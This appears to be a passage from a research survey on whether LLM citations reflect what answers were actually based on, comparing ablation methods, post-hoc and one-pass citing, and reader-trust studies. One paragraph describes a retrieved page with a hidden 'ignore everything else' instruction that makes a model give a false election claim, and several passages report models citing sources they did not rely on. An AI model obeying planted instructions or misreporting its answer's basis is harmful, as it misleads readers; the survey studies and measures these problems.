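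That assumption keeps the number of runs manageable. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, only two of the context's 98 sentences mattered much, and 32 runs were enough for a good fit. The effect of removing both sentences was roughly the sum of the effects of removing each one, as a linear model requires. The method still takes about 32 times as much computation as generating the answer, but the runs can be done in parallel and reused for every statement in the answer.

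On LongBench-Cite, ContextCite reached an F1 of 64.3 with 32 runs and 68.9 with 256, well below SelfCite. *SelfCite* attributes the gap to its re-ranking of candidates that are already good, whereas ContextCite estimates every sentence's importance from scratch. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the two methods added citations to answers from different models, and the benchmark measures whether the cited text supports the answer, while ContextCite identifies the text that caused the model to give it.

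The text that causes an answer differs most clearly from the text that supports it when a retrieved page contains a hidden instruction. If a model follows an instruction to ignore everything else and say that a candidate has left an election, the instruction causes the answer but is not evidence for it. ContextCite ranked such instructions as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. A support checker would look for a news report instead, and might find one that repeats the false claim.

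### What each kind of score can establish

Support scores compare only finished texts, so using them can make citations more correct without showing what the model based its answer on. Ablation scores come from rerunning the model, so they can add evidence about that basis that comparing texts can't provide.

Abbas and colleagues compared the two kinds of score on answers whose basis they had established with their swap test. An entailment score distinguished answers based on memory from those based on context with an average AUROC of 0.51 across six models, where 0.5 is chance. Versions of SelfCite's drop and hold, computed passage by passage, averaged 0.59 and 0.67. The best signals, at 0.79, measured how much the context changed the model's prediction at the disputed date or number, a change that is diluted when averaged over a whole sentence.

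They explain the entailment result by saying that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That doesn't fit this experiment, because the swap had removed the true value from every passage. None of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's 35 answers from memory cited a passage containing the answer's value, so a good verifier should have caught them all. The entailment models apparently missed changed dates and numbers. The conclusion still holds for ordinary use, where nobody alters the passages, because the cited passage often agrees with the answer and even a perfect verifier would accept the citation.

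Influence and support work well together as signals. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used ContextCite to find the sentences that most influenced a model's statement, then asked the model whether those sentences supported it. This predicted whether an answer was correct better than checking the answer against the whole context did. When the most influential sentences don't support a statement, the model may well have misread the context.

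### Duplicates, memory and the choice of benchmark

Duplicate sources affect SelfCite less than they affect a test that removes one document at a time, provided that the model proposes citing the duplicates together. The obscure fact from the first section appeared in two documents. For a citation of one copy, the probability is 0.88 without that copy and 0.87 with only that copy, so the score is −0.01. If the probability is 0.20 without both copies and 0.89 with only those two, the score for citing both is 1.49. SelfCite would then cite both, although the score still can't show which copy the model used.

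The rule handles answers from memory less well. For the "Berlin" answer in the same section, citing document 1 scores log(0.99/0.98), or 0.01, and citing the night-life document scores −0.02. If the answer's probability is 0.96 with no documents, citing nothing scores log(0.96/0.99), or −0.03. The rule therefore selects document 1, even though the answer didn't depend on any document. This happens because the rule picks the highest-scoring candidate and has no minimum score, so it favours some citation over none whenever the context makes the statement even slightly more probable.

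A minimum score would help only if low scores reliably indicated that the model had relied on memory. At its most precise setting, the best detector from Abbas and colleagues was right about only 45% of the citations it flagged, so deleting them all would have removed more faithful citations than unfaithful ones. Such detectors also need the probabilities that a model assigns to a fixed text, which closed frontier models don't provide.

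Ablation can miss real dependence on a document too. If an answer reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", ContextCite keeps the first sentence in place when it removes the source. The age follows from that sentence, so the method may find no source for it. Removing a sentence can also change what its neighbours mean, for example by making a following "he" seem to refer to someone else.

LongBench-Cite measures only whether citations support the statements they are attached to, so its results don't settle how well ablation scores identify the text the model relied on. SelfCite's gain of 5.3 points therefore shows that sentences the model depends on also tend to be good evidence, but not how many citations became faithful. SelfCite chose its citations by ablation, so rescoring them the same way would be circular. A fair test would need an independent intervention, such as the swap.

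Other evaluations have the same restriction, and some papers state it explicitly. *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) studies what happens to citations when a system shortens the retrieved documents. It states that it measures source support and does not test causal faithfulness.

### One remembered answer, four treatments

In one case from Wallat and colleagues, a model answers "Berlin" from memory and cites the document about nightlife. A system could handle that answer in four ways.

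| Treatment | Evidence that Berlin is the capital | What the reader may infer about the basis |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the citation | None in the cited document | Nothing, and taking the citation at its word would be a mistake |
| Delete the citation | None offered | At most that a citation failed a test, if the reader knows that the system deletes them |
| Replace it with document 1 | Good | Nothing, and the mistake is now harder to notice |
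| Delete the statement | None, because the answer is gone | Nothing |

A careful reader can discover a problem from a bad citation if it is left in place. Replacing it helps readers who only want to check the fact, which may be all anyone needs for the capital of Germany. Replacement does more harm when the remembered answer is out of date, because a matcher could find an old article that supports the answer and pass over a newer one that contradicts it, as happened in the search for California's peaches.

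Deleting the citation removes a false report of what the answer was based on, but the reader then can't tell whether the model answered from memory, the citation failed an entailment test, or the model never cited anything. Deleting the whole statement avoids an unsupported claim but also removes a true answer. VeriCite might recover that answer in its second stage by asking the model to answer from document 1 alone. The new citation would be correct, but the model could still be answering from memory.

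A label could be more informative than any of these. If the model still answers "Berlin" with every document removed, the label can state that the model gives the same answer without the documents, but not that it ignored them. Abbas and colleagues examined 220 statements whose disputed value the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could produce with no context. When the model had an altered passage to read, 191 of those statements followed the passage.

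## Comparisons of citing within the answer and citing as a separate task

CiteFix and SelfCite start with an answer and citations that a model wrote together. A developer can instead make citing a separate task. Several studies compare the two approaches, but they measure whether citations support the answer or match marked evidence, not whether the model used the cited sources.

### Four ways to build a citing system

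In the simplest design, the model generates the answer and its citation markers in one pass. Each marker becomes part of the context for the text that follows, so an instruction about citing can also change the answer.

A system can also choose its evidence before it writes. Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, divide the work into three steps:

1. The model copies relevant passages word for word from the documents.
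2. It groups the passages into ordered clusters, one for each sentence it will write.
3. It writes one sentence at a time, using that sentence's cluster and the sentences already written.

Each cluster then becomes the citation for its sentence. One experiment compared a version that merges the last two steps with one-pass citing of whole documents, using Google's Gemini for both. On questions that needed long answers, annotators judged 94.4% of the merged version's sentences fully supported, against 87.6% for one-pass citing, and took 35 seconds instead of 59 to check a text. On summaries, checking time fell from 47 to 22 seconds, but support also fell, from 89.3% to 79.9%.

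Choosing evidence first should bring the citation closer to what the answer is based on, but doesn't guarantee that they match. The model sees the chosen passages highlighted inside the documents, so it can still read the text around them. When sentences lacked full support, the missing details often appeared next to the highlighted passage. The model can also draw on memory, or determine the answer before it selects evidence, as in the select-then-predict systems described earlier.

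Post-hoc citation starts from a finished answer. *LAQuer* (Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2025) postpones citing until a reader highlights part of the text, such as "They deserve to know what they are eating". The system rewrites the highlighted words so that they make sense alone, replacing "They" with "consumers", and then looks for source passages that support the rewritten text.

Finally, a citing component can run in parallel with the answering one. Both receive the question and the documents, but neither receives the other's output, so they may disagree. If the documents give two dates for an event, the answer may state one while the citing component picks the passage with the other. *How Do LLMs Cite?* infers, on weak evidence, a similar parallel process inside a single model. The comparisons below don't test the parallel design.

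| Design | Changes that leave the answer alone | Changes that require a new answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and citations in one pass | Corrections to the finished markers | Citation format, instructions and length of citable passages |
| Evidence first | How the system displays the chosen passages | Adding or removing evidence |
| Citations afterwards | Search method, number and length of citations, documents searched | None |
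| Citer beside the answer | The citer's model, training and thresholds | None, unless the two components share weights |

### Rationales as a separate training task

An older experiment separated answers from rationales in the same way. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, had PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, write a label and a rationale for each training example. They then trained much smaller T5 models on two tasks with the same inputs, using a prefix to tell the model whether to produce the label or the rationale. The training loss adds the errors on the two tasks, with *λ* setting the weight of the rationales:

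$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \lambda L_{\text{rationale}}$$

In use, the small model can give a label without writing a rationale. The table shows the 220-million-parameter version's accuracy on two sets of inference problems (e-SNLI and ANLI), commonsense questions and arithmetic word problems.

| Training | e-SNLI | ANLI | Commonsense | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 88.38 | 43.58 | 62.19 | 62.63 |
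| Rationale and label as one text | 88.88 | 43.50 | 61.37 | 63.00 |
| Rationale and label as separate tasks | 89.51 | 49.58 | 63.29 | 65.50 |

Training the model to write rationales as a separate task improved its labels on all four datasets, while training it to write the label and rationale as one text made little difference. Rationales therefore helped the model learn, although it does not use them when it labels a new example.

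In the multi-task reasoning arrangement described earlier, a developer can re-rank or rewrite a rationale without changing the label. PaLM wrote the training rationales to justify its own labels, so the small model learned to imitate PaLM's justifications rather than to report how it chose its own labels. The two tasks share weights, so further training on rationales could still change later labels.

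### Coverage against correctness

Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared four methods that cite while writing the answer (one-pass) with four that add citations afterwards (post-hoc), mostly using Llama-3.1-8B. They measured correctness as the F1 of a system's citations against reference citations, and coverage as the share of reference citations that appear in the response. The "basic" methods below add the same kind of document search to one-pass and post-hoc citing. The "advanced" one-pass method reasons step by step before citing, while the advanced post-hoc method repeatedly retrieves, attaches and checks citations.

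| Dataset and methods | Correctness, one pass | Correctness, post-hoc | Coverage, one pass | Coverage, post-hoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE, basic | 31.9 | 34.0 | 34.0 | 62.0 |
| ALCE, advanced | 20.5 | 42.2 | 37.2 | 74.8 |
| LongBench-Cite, basic | 16.7 | 9.3 | 57.7 | 78.0 |
| LongBench-Cite, advanced | 12.1 | 11.5 | 65.2 | 78.2 |
| REASONS, basic | 28.2 | 27.2 | 80.2 | 81.4 |
| REASONS, advanced | 27.2 | 25.9 | 97.0 | 98.9 |
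| FEVER, basic | 76.9 | 67.1 | 70.2 | 75.4 |
| FEVER, advanced | 93.7 | 76.6 | 27.2 | 74.4 |

Post-hoc citing had higher coverage than one-pass citing in all eight comparisons. It had lower correctness in six, all but the two on ALCE, a set of open-domain questions. Saxena and colleagues recommend post-hoc citing for most high-stakes uses and one-pass citing where precision matters most, such as strict checking of claims. In some cases, document search mattered more than when the citations were added. On FEVER, it raised the correctness of one-pass citing from 27.2% to 76.9%.

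The results provide less evidence about answering than the use of four datasets suggests, because on two of them the system only has to find a source for a given statement. REASONS supplies a sentence from a scientific paper, and FEVER supplies a claim. The coverage figures are also hard to interpret. Coverage is defined almost the same way as citation recall, yet the advanced one-pass method on FEVER had a recall of 88.1% and a coverage of 27.2%.

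Another post-hoc method, which used a prompt without document search, scored an implausible 88.1% for correctness on ALCE, more than twice the advanced method's score. Its prompt is an instruction to answer, insert citations and return everything together, so the method may not separate answering from citing.

### Repairing citations and finding them separately

The word "post-hoc" also covers different things in different papers. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, present FullCite, in which a model follows each claim with a document identifier and a word-for-word snippet. They tested three settings:

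- In the baseline setting, a prompt asks for this format and nothing enforces it.
- In the constrained setting, a program blocks any next token that would break the format or depart from the document's wording.
- In the post-hoc setting, the model writes freely, and a program replaces an inexact snippet with the closest passage in the document the model named.

FullCite's post-hoc setting therefore repairs citations that the model has already chosen. For comparison, FullCite also tests citing as a separate task, in which Gemma-3-12B answers without citations and a retriever then finds supporting sentences. The F1 scores below measure how well the cited snippets matched the marked evidence.

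| Setting | Model | ASQA | BioASQ | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Qwen3-8B | 12.8 | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| Baseline | Gemma-3-12B | 12.4 | 28.8 | 16.0 |
| Constrained | Qwen3-8B | 55.1 | 17.4 | 27.2 |
| Constrained | Gemma-3-12B | 30.0 | 20.8 | 27.3 |
| Post-hoc repair | Qwen3-8B | 61.9 | 24.2 | 28.4 |
| Post-hoc repair | Gemma-3-12B | 41.8 | 20.9 | 30.1 |
| Separate retrieval | Gemma-3-12B | 75.1 | 16.8 | 32.7 |

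Separate retrieval gave Gemma its best scores on ASQA and ExpertQA but its worst on BioASQ, which contains biomedical questions. ASQA was an easy test for a retriever because each question came with only 1.6 documents on average.

The citation format also affected the answers. On BioASQ's yes-or-no questions, the F1 score for answers was 38.6 without citations, 81.8 in the baseline setting, 69.5 with repair and 63.9 with constraints. Yeginbergen and colleagues warn that the baseline score is misleading, because the models often answered these questions without citing anything. In the repair and constrained settings, the system retries if a citation is invalid, and after three failed retries replies that it can't answer from the documents. This happened about 40% of the time on ASQA, whereas a system that adds citations to a finished answer can keep the answer even if the citing fails.

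Similarity scores can also overstate the quality of one-pass citations. With Gemma on ASQA, the average similarity between a claim and its cited text was 73.5 for one-pass citations after repair and 42.9 for separate retrieval. Yet separate retrieval matched the marked evidence far more often. The researchers suggest that writing a claim and its citation together makes them more alike, whether or not the source supports the claim.

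### Scoring citations only when the answer is right

A model that gives a wrong answer may have no good source to cite, so an ordinary citation score partly measures answer accuracy. Buchmann and Gurevych avoid this with CiteControl, a benchmark that scores citations only for questions the model answered correctly. Their example is a question about when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document states that Kinshasa is the capital, and another reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. Answering "1960" is a response failure, while giving the right date without citing both documents is a citation failure.

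They tested 18 models on four datasets, with about 20 documents per question. When one document was enough, models with more than 3 billion parameters cited it over 95% of the time. Performance fell on MuSiQue, where an answer needs two to four linked documents, and on NeoQA, where the model has to link facts or calculate the time between events. Recall in the table is the average percentage of the necessary documents that a model cited.

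| Model | MuSiQue: correct answers | MuSiQue: recall, all questions | MuSiQue: recall when correct | NeoQA: recall when correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11.5 | 10.0 | 14.1 | 8.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.7 | 39.1 | 46.0 | 48.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.4 | 44.7 | 54.3 | 61.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 29.6 | 41.1 | 49.1 | 61.4 |
| Ministral-8B | 26.7 | 31.3 | 44.0 | 52.5 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 50.0 | 61.5 | 70.1 | 73.2 |
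| Phi-4-Mini | 21.8 | 41.2 | 53.5 | 63.0 |
| Phi-4 | 36.3 | 64.7 | 75.4 | 72.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.1 | 30.5 | 50.0 | 35.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29.7 | 31.8 | 40.9 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.7 | 44.0 | 63.2 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.4 | 54.9 | 68.0 | 80.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.3 | 57.8 | 69.7 | 79.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.4 | 62.5 | 76.1 | 81.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 48.3 | 51.1 | 63.3 | 82.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 63.8 | 66.2 | 74.2 | 91.1 |
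| GPT-5 Mini | 64.5 | 73.2 | 80.5 | 91.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 68.6 | 80.2 | 87.0 | 93.8 |

Even GPT-5.2, the best of the 18 models, failed to cite 13% of the necessary documents on MuSiQue when its answer was right. Models usually cited the document containing the answer but missed those needed for earlier steps. For example, a model might cite the report of the coup but not the document naming the capital. A drawback of scoring only correct answers is that each model is scored on different questions. The 50.0 for Qwen3-0.6B is based on about 27 answers.

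Given the question and the correct answer, a separate retriever called Dragon found 70.4% of the necessary documents on MuSiQue. This was a higher share than 13 of the 18 models cited when they answered correctly.

High recall doesn't show that a model used the documents. On MuSiQue, models cited more of the necessary documents when the relevant information had probably been in their training data. Buchmann and Gurevych had expected the opposite, but the result fits the earlier suggestion that models find support more easily for what they already know.

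### Combining three kinds of score

Buchmann and Gurevych also built Citention, which scores every document in three ways. A generation score is the probability the model gave to the citation it wrote, or zero if it didn't cite the document. Attention scores measure how much the model's attention heads focus on the document when processing the answer. Retrieval scores compare the document with the question and the answer. If *M<sub>i</sub>(d)* is one method's score for document *d*, the combined score is:

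$$M(d)=\sum_i w_i M_i(d)+b$$

The researchers fitted the weights *w<sub>i</sub>* and the constant *b* on questions with known evidence. The system then cites the highest-scoring documents and leaves the answer unchanged.

Citention was tested on six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For every model, combining all three kinds of score gave an average relative improvement of at least 5% over generated citations. It helped on every dataset except a set of government reports, on which Qwen3-32B did no better. The methods complement each other because attention is good at finding the document that contains the answer, while a retriever can use the question to find the earlier links in the chain of evidence. The tests did not include GPT-5.2, so the gain for stronger models is unknown.

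One of the attention methods learned its weights from ablations, so its score partly reflects what affected the output. Once the system adds that score to the retrieval scores, nobody can tell from the total whether a document ranked highly because the model depended on it or because its wording was similar.

### Why one-pass results can't separate answering from citing

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, varied the length of the passages a model could cite. They divided each document into numbered chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences and had four models answer 585 questions with citations in one pass. The models always received the full document, so only the divisions changed. The table compares single-sentence chunks with the chunk size that gave each model the highest citation F1.

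| Model | Best chunk size | Relative gain in citation F1 | Correct answers, single sentences | Correct answers, best size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 27.8% | 63.1% | 61.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 32 | 58.8% | 56.4% | 56.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32 | 25.5% | 71.9% | 72.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16 | 18.2% | 59.0% | 61.6% |

Larger chunks improved citations much more than they changed the share of correct answers. This may be partly because a single sentence often makes no sense alone, for example when it uses "he" for someone named in the sentence before. The scoring also favours larger chunks, since a chunk counts as relevant if any part of it is. Wang and colleagues reply that recall doesn't have this bias and usually falls at the largest sizes. Their reply explains why very large chunks do worse, but not how much of the gain over single sentences is real.

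Stable accuracy also doesn't mean that the answers stayed the same. A model can get some questions newly right and others newly wrong, or word its statements so that they are easier to support. Let *q* be the question, *a* the answer, *c* the citations and *D<sub>k</sub>* the document in chunks of *k* sentences. One-pass and post-hoc citing then correspond to:

$$p(a,c\mid q,D_k)\qquad\text{and}\qquad p(a\mid q,D)\,p(c\mid a,q,D_k)$$

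When a model answers and cites in one pass, changing the chunk size *k* can change both the answer and the citations. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their results therefore can't show whether short chunks disrupt the reasoning or only the citing. With the post-hoc design, an experimenter could keep each answer fixed and request citations at every chunk size, so any difference would have to come from the citing. This still wouldn't show whether the model had reasoned from the evidence it cites.

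### Is support enough?

A citation from a separate citer is a prediction that a source supports a statement. Developers can test it against human judgments, re-rank the candidates or set a minimum score. These changes can't make it a less faithful report of the answer's basis, because it was never such a report. Citations written along with the answer look more like one, but as *How Do LLMs Cite?* points out, they aren't necessarily faithful either. Readers need a way to tell which kind of citation they are seeing, such as a label on sources that the system found after writing the answer.

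For many questions, such as what the capital of Germany is, a reader only needs a source that supports the answer. People also cite after the fact, as when an encyclopedia editor adds a source to a sentence someone else wrote from memory. Developers can also improve a separate citation system without risk of making the answers worse.

Knowing that a source supports the answer is less useful when the answer chooses between options. Suppose a hospital's AI assistant recommends drug A because its training data favoured that drug. The retrieved documents include one trial that favours A and two better trials that favour B. A separate citer attaches the trial for A. The citation is correct, but it doesn't show the doctor that the documents as a whole favour B. Having the citer also look for contrary evidence would solve the problem here, and probably wherever the documents can settle the question.

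It wouldn't help if the biased answer rests on true statements that nothing contradicts. Suppose a screening tool rejects a job applicant, explains that she has only two years' experience and cites her CV, which supports that statement. But if the tool would have accepted the same CV under a different name, the citation doesn't show what decided the case. Someone would have to change the name and run the tool again to find out.

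Knowing which source an answer was based on also matters when a source turns out to be unreliable. If a journal retracts a paper, a hospital may want to find every stored answer that depended on it. Searching the citations works only if they are faithful. If they were chosen in a separate step, the search may miss answers that were based on the retracted paper but cite another paper that agrees with it. It may also return answers that cite the retracted paper but were based on something else.

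The hospital could instead check whether each answer still has support without the retracted paper. That may be enough if the remaining sources are independent, but a review article that repeats the retracted finding would still appear to support the answer. If the hospital kept a record of the documents in each input, it could check only the answers whose inputs included the paper. That record wouldn't cover anything the model had learned from the paper in training.

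### Citations and readers' trust

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, ran a randomized trial with 303 people. Each participant asked ten questions of their own and rated their trust in ChatGPT's answers from 1 to 10. Depending on their group, they saw zero, one or five citations. The citations came from a web search run on each finished answer, so the answer could not have been based on them. Some participants instead saw random links taken from other people's questions.

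Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, and five citations raised trust no more than one did. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones. According to the study's abstract, even random citations raised trust, but the direct comparison in the main text covers only random citations that participants had checked. Those answers averaged 7.55, against 7.73 for answers without citations, and the difference wasn't significant. The analysis also treats about 3,000 ratings as independent although each person gave ten, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

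Participants checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers, and even hovering over a citation number to see the web address counted as a check. People who checked tended to trust the answer less, perhaps because they were already doubtful. Citations can evidently raise trust even when the answer isn't based on them and readers don't open the source.

The trial doesn't show what readers believed a citation meant. In a follow-up, researchers could show everyone the same answers and sources, but tell one group that the model had drawn on the sources and another that a search had found them afterwards. If trust differed between the groups, readers would be treating a citation as more than evidence that the source supports the answer.
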